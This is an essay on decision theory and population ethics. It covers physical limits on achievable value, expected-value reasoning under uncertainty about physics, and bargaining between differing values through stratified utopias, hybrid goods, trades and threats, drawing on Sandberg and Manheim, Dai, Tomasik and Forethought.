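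In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that our decisions can create only a finite amount of value unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. They assume a single universe in which nothing travels faster than light and the laws of thermodynamics always hold. They also assume that minds are physical, and that values either depend on the physical world or are limited to what physical brains can conceive.

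The speed of light limits how much matter anyone can reach. Space is expanding faster and faster, so most distant galaxies will always outrun a traveller from Earth. If *a*(*t*) is the scale of the universe at time *t*, the farthest place that light leaving now can ever reach is at a distance of

χ = *c* ∫ d*t*/*a*(*t*),

where the integral runs from now into the endless future. It is finite if *w*, the ratio of pressure to density in whatever dominates the universe, stays below −1/3. Measurements put *w* at about −0.98. The limit is then 14.5 billion light years away, and the matter within it is finite.

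Time is limited too. According to current theories, ordinary matter eventually decays and black holes evaporate, leaving isolated particles. Dyson's hibernating civilization could think forever only in a universe that keeps getting colder. Accelerating expansion prevents this cooling from continuing forever, because it leaves a faint radiation that keeps the temperature above a fixed minimum.

A finite region with finite energy can also store only a finite amount of information. One well-tested bound for the reachable universe is about 10¹²² bits, so there are only finitely many distinguishable ways to arrange what we can reach.

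These limits would affect economic growth fairly soon. At 2% a year, the world economy would be about 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size in 100,000 years, but by then nobody could have travelled much beyond the Milky Way. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that even if the whole mass of the galaxy were instantly turned into people, each producing as much as the entire world does today, the return on everything humanity could invest now would average only about 0.1% a year. The volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any steady percentage growth eventually outpaces that.

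### Infinitely better, with finite numbers

Sandberg and Manheim argue that valuing one good infinitely more than another does not require infinite value in a finite universe, because finite numbers can represent this preference when there are only finitely many units of each good.

Suppose there can be at most 10 units each of goods A, B and C. The agent prefers one unit of A to any amount of B and C, and one unit of B to any amount of C. We can value C at 1 per unit, B at 11 and A at 121. Ten units of B and ten of C are then worth 120, still less than one unit of A. (Sandberg and Manheim's own formula values A at 101, which is too low, since ten units of B are worth 110.)

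These numbers reproduce the agent's ranking of worlds but not necessarily its choices between lotteries. No finite ratio between the values of A and B can represent an agent that prefers any chance of A, however small, to B for certain. Sandberg and Manheim answer that some probabilities are too small to matter. They say you should not let an outcome's probability guide your decisions if no evidence the universe could contain would convince you that the outcome had happened. This argument is less persuasive for an agent that cares about what happens and not about what it will believe, because things can happen without anyone being able to confirm them.

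### A best world within reach

If Sandberg and Manheim are right about physics, an agent can reach only finitely many distinguishable worlds, so an agent that can rank them all has a best one. This rules out an endless series of better worlds and endlessly thinner slices of the cake. If the ranking has gaps but no cycles, there is still at least one reachable world that no other reachable world beats. Finite value also makes it meaningful to ask how close we are to the best, whereas any finite amount of value is a zero fraction of an infinite amount.

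The argument does not apply to the other senses of "possible". Larger universes are logically possible, and the same laws of nature might allow a universe that began with more matter. The finite size of a universe also cannot determine an agent's exchange rate between joy and discovery.

Our universe may be infinite beyond the part we can reach. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that many ways of extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds let us reason as if only the part we can affect existed. An agent that values variety may not be able to do this, because the worth of a new life can then depend on whether similar lives exist elsewhere.

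### If the limits are not final

An agent that is sure of the physical limits can ignore what would happen without them. But Sandberg and Manheim concede that any chance that these limits are wrong makes the expected value infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson similarly point out that the possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total value of every option infinite or undefined.

A small chance of exceeding the limits of known physics could determine what an agent with unbounded utility chooses, even if the possible gain is finite. Suppose known physics allows 3,000 units of joy, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that the agent could find a way to make a trillion. An agent whose utility equals the number of units of joy, *J*, would give up the 3,000 units for that chance, while an agent with the bounded utility *J*/(*J* + 30) would keep them.

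In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai (2018) considers what a total utilitarian might do given that our universe may be a simulation running inside a much larger one. Our descendants might escape by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it, or the simulators might let them out from kindness or a wish for company. Dai suggests that a future superintelligence use some of this universe's resources to look for larger universes that our decisions could affect, and then work out what to do.

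Such a search could go wrong at many points, and no experiment would reveal the mistake. The agent might misjudge the odds or not know how to value the strange things it found. Dai therefore gives priority to improving humanity's philosophical competence, and hopes that advanced AI will help correct people's philosophical errors. Dai is unsure whether the argument is a form of Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger gets money by making an almost certainly false promise of an enormous reward. For now, Dai proposes only getting into a position to find out.

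Sandberg and Manheim reply instead that we cannot repeat or hedge a gamble on what the laws of physics are. This undermines a common justification for maximizing expected value, which is that gains and losses even out over many gambles. An agent therefore has a reason to be cautious if it maximizes expected value only as a long-run policy, but not if its utility function already describes how it wants to treat a single gamble.

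### A bargain over the size of the universe

*Beyond Astronomical Waste* also refers to Dai's earlier argument that a total utilitarian should have traded influence in a small universe for influence in a large one. Such a trade can benefit both sides when only one of them has unbounded values.

Suppose the universe is equally likely to contain 100 or 1,000,000 units of matter. One value is linear in matter. The other saturates, so that *m* units of matter give it *m*/(*m* + 10). They can split the matter equally whatever its amount, or agree in advance that the saturating value gets everything in the small universe and 40% in the large one:

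| | Linear value, expected | Saturating value, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split in both universes | 250,025 | 0.917 |
| Bargain | 300,000 | 0.955 |

Both values are better satisfied under the bargain. The linear value gets 50 fewer units in the small universe but 100,000 more in the large one, where the other value loses very little.

If the universe then turns out to be small, the linear value gets nothing. Dai argued that a total utilitarian should behave as if the bargain had been made, but granted that total utilitarians may not accept this. They have an obvious reason not to, since nobody made the bargain and keeping to it now only leaves them worse off.

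### One galaxy for one view, the rest for another

People can also share a universe of known size when some need far more resources than others to satisfy their values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No easy eutopia* by MacAskill and Moorhouse, describes a hypothetical society where a common-sense utopia would almost fully satisfy most people and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, the total utilitarians would lose about one part in 20 billion of what they could have had alone.

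Groups can also gain from trade if they want different resources. Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines one group that wants planets with iron and carbon, to make steel paperclips, and another that wants stars, to power simulations of flourishing lives. Suppose there are 100 planets and 100 stars, and each group gets 3 units of value from each one of the kind it prefers and 1 from each of the other kind. An equal split of both resources gives each group 200 units, but each gets 300 if the first group takes all the planets and the second takes all the stars. Both groups' values are linear in resources, so the gain comes entirely from their different preferences.

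A *stratified utopia*, proposed in 2025, divides the universe between values by distance. The Earth and its surroundings are used according to ordinary human values, and distant galaxies according to more unusual ones. Near the Earth, people live much as they do now, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Farther out there are much longer lives, then simulated worlds and minds unlike ours, and finally matter arranged in whatever way is best under the most demanding theory of value. If 99% of one value's possible worth comes from nearby resources and 99% of the other's comes from distant ones, dividing every region equally achieves half of each, while stratifying achieves 99% of each.

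The arrangement depends on ordinary values staying local, and Forethought warns that wealth may change this. Once people have all the comforts they want, they may spend the rest on things they never get enough of, such as more copies of themselves or galaxies to own as collector's items. A bargain made before people are rich could satisfy them with few resources, but the same people might later want as much as they could get.

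Distance also makes a bargain hard to enforce. Tomasik considers a parliament at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light years across. Representatives from the edge, sent as radio signals, would take 55 million years to arrive, and the parliament's decisions would take as long to get back. Even in a trillion years, it could hold only about 10,000 rounds of talks, and parties in distant galaxies might cheat in between. He suggests that the parties divide the universe before the first probes leave, or send out probes that all carry the same compromise.

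### When one use of matter serves both

Dividing the galaxies helps much less when two values are linear and require the same matter. However much matter there is, an equal split between joy and discovery produces only half as much of each as devoting all the matter to it would. Tomasik notes that when two linear values exclude each other, splitting the matter is no better in expectation than giving all of it to one value at random.

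The exception is what Forethought calls a *hybrid good*, a single use of resources that serves both views. If a hedonist wants bliss and someone else wants wisdom, they could create beings that are both very blissful and very wise.

Suppose a unit of matter, which could give 3 units of joy or 2 of discovery, gives 2.4 units of joy and 1.6 of discovery in a hybrid use:

| Use of 100 units of matter | Joy | Discovery | Share of the best for each value |
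|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 150 | 100 | 50% / 50% |
| All hybrid | 240 | 160 | 80% / 80% |

Suppose a unit of matter in the hybrid gives a fraction *p* of the most joy it could give and a fraction *q* of the most discovery. Putting all the matter into the hybrid beats an equal split on both values only if *p* and *q* are both more than 1/2, and here both are 0.8.

A lopsided hybrid can still help if the agent uses it for only part of the matter. Suppose it gives 2.7 units of joy but only 0.6 of discovery per unit of matter, so *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.3. Using it for all the matter would produce less discovery than an equal split does. But using it for 62.5 units of matter and making only discovery with the other 37.5 gives about 169 units of joy and 112.5 of discovery, more of both than an equal split gives. In general, a hybrid can improve on an equal split whenever *p* + *q* is more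 than 1.

Tomasik gives an example in which one side gives up nothing by making the hybrid. One group wants only paperclips and has twice as much power as another that wants only staples. They split 90 units of steel 60 to 30, and each unit makes one paperclip or one staple. Then the second group finds a staple design that can hold paperclips. Suppose every two such staples include one paperclip without using extra steel. If the staple makers now get 36 units, there are 36 staples instead of 30 and 54 + 18 = 72 paperclips instead of 60, so both groups do better. The new design gives the staple makers more bargaining power but no other kind of power.

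Forethought doubts that good hybrids will be common between linear views. If each view's best use of matter is very specific and far better than almost anything else, a design meant to serve both views may be poor on both. A hybrid that achieves only 10% of the best possible value on each view is much worse than splitting the resources. Similar views can be the hardest to combine. Two people who care about worshipping different gods may find no act that serves both, though either could probably reach a deal with someone who cares mostly about the environment.

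### Utopias that are bad for others

Stratification assumes that each side is at worst indifferent to what the other does with its share. But some people's utopias are bad by other people's values. One person may see wild nature as a place of terrible suffering that we should end, while another may see a world in which machines manage every animal's life as a kind of torture. If each of them gets half the universe, each half will contain something the other person finds terrible.

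Suppose two groups with conflicting values divide 100 galaxies equally. Each group gains 1 for every galaxy used its own way and loses *d* for every galaxy used the other way, so its total is 50 − 50*d*. If *d* is 1/2, each gets 25, and sharing is worthwhile. If *d* is 2, each gets −50, and both would prefer to leave every galaxy empty.

A defender of stratification can reply that people who care about total suffering care far more about distant galaxies than about the Earth, so they might accept wild nature here in return for influence there. This does not help if a value concerns only the Earth, or if two religions want different buildings on the same holy site. Tomasik adds that offering people money to give up something sacred can make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept another sacred thing in exchange.

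His main example shows that even opposed groups can sometimes reach a deal. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, and each group has a 50% chance of winning control of the future. If each scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for both. But the ecologists may care most about the diversity of species and about large animals. The welfarists could remove most of the suffering while keeping the animals the ecologists value most, perhaps with some lifelike robots that do not suffer. If both groups score this compromise at 60, both prefer it to fighting.

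Some groups would rather fight than share. Tomasik imagines an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. To this agent, a 50% chance of winning all the matter, *M*, is worth *M*²/2, while half the matter for certain is worth only *M*²/4.

### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, the world is worse by his values than if Alice had not been there.

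If people carry out even a few such threats, the future could lose most of its value according to views that give great weight to bad things or that limit goods and bads separately. Forethought thinks it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even at some sacrifice, but says it has not looked into them deeply.

### One agent with both values

An agent that holds both values has no rival to threaten it and no contract to enforce, but it can still use some of the arrangements that benefit groups. If a hybrid gives more joy and more discovery than an equal split, both values give the agent a reason to prefer it, whether or not other agents exist.

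To judge the Milky Way arrangement, an agent needs only a very rough comparison between its values. Suppose an agent is partly a total utilitarian and partly wants one common-sense utopia, and scores each value from 0 to 1. Using the Milky Way for the utopia lowers the utilitarian score by about one 20-billionth and raises the utopia score from 0 to nearly 1. This is better unless the agent gives total utilitarianism about 20 billion times as much weight. If common-sense utopias are also bad by the agent's other value, the loss is larger, but a single galaxy would have to be enormously bad to change the result.

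A good hybrid also reduces the need for an exact exchange rate. If a unit of discovery is worth *r* units of joy, devoting everything to joy is worth 300 and devoting everything to discovery is worth 200*r*. The hybrid that gives 240 joy and 160 discovery is worth 240 + 160*r*, which makes it the best option for any *r* between 0.375 and 6. Without it, the agent has to know whether *r* is above or below 1.5 to choose between joy and discovery. The lopsided hybrid is best over a narrower range, from 0.5 to about 1.9. A hybrid is best for some range of rates exactly when *p* + *q* is more than 1, which is also when two groups can use it to improve on an equal split.

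The terms of a deal between groups are harder to carry over, because they depend on what would happen without a deal. Tomasik bases that outcome on each side's chance of winning a fight. If the ecologists had an 80% chance and the welfarists 20%, fighting would give them expected scores of 80 and 20. On one assumption about which compromises are possible, the Nash rule gives them about 88 and 34. Tomasik regrets that power decides so much but sees no way to avoid this.

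An agent's values do not fight each other, so they have no chances of winning to use as weights. The strength of each desire could be used instead, but the desire that moves the agent most often may not be the one it would give the most weight after reflection. An agent that is unsure which of its values is right could weight each by its credence in it, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do for moral theories. An agent that is sure it wants both joy and discovery has no such credences. If it can find no hybrid with *p* + *q* above 1, it still has to decide whether a unit of discovery is worth more or less than 1.5 units of joy.
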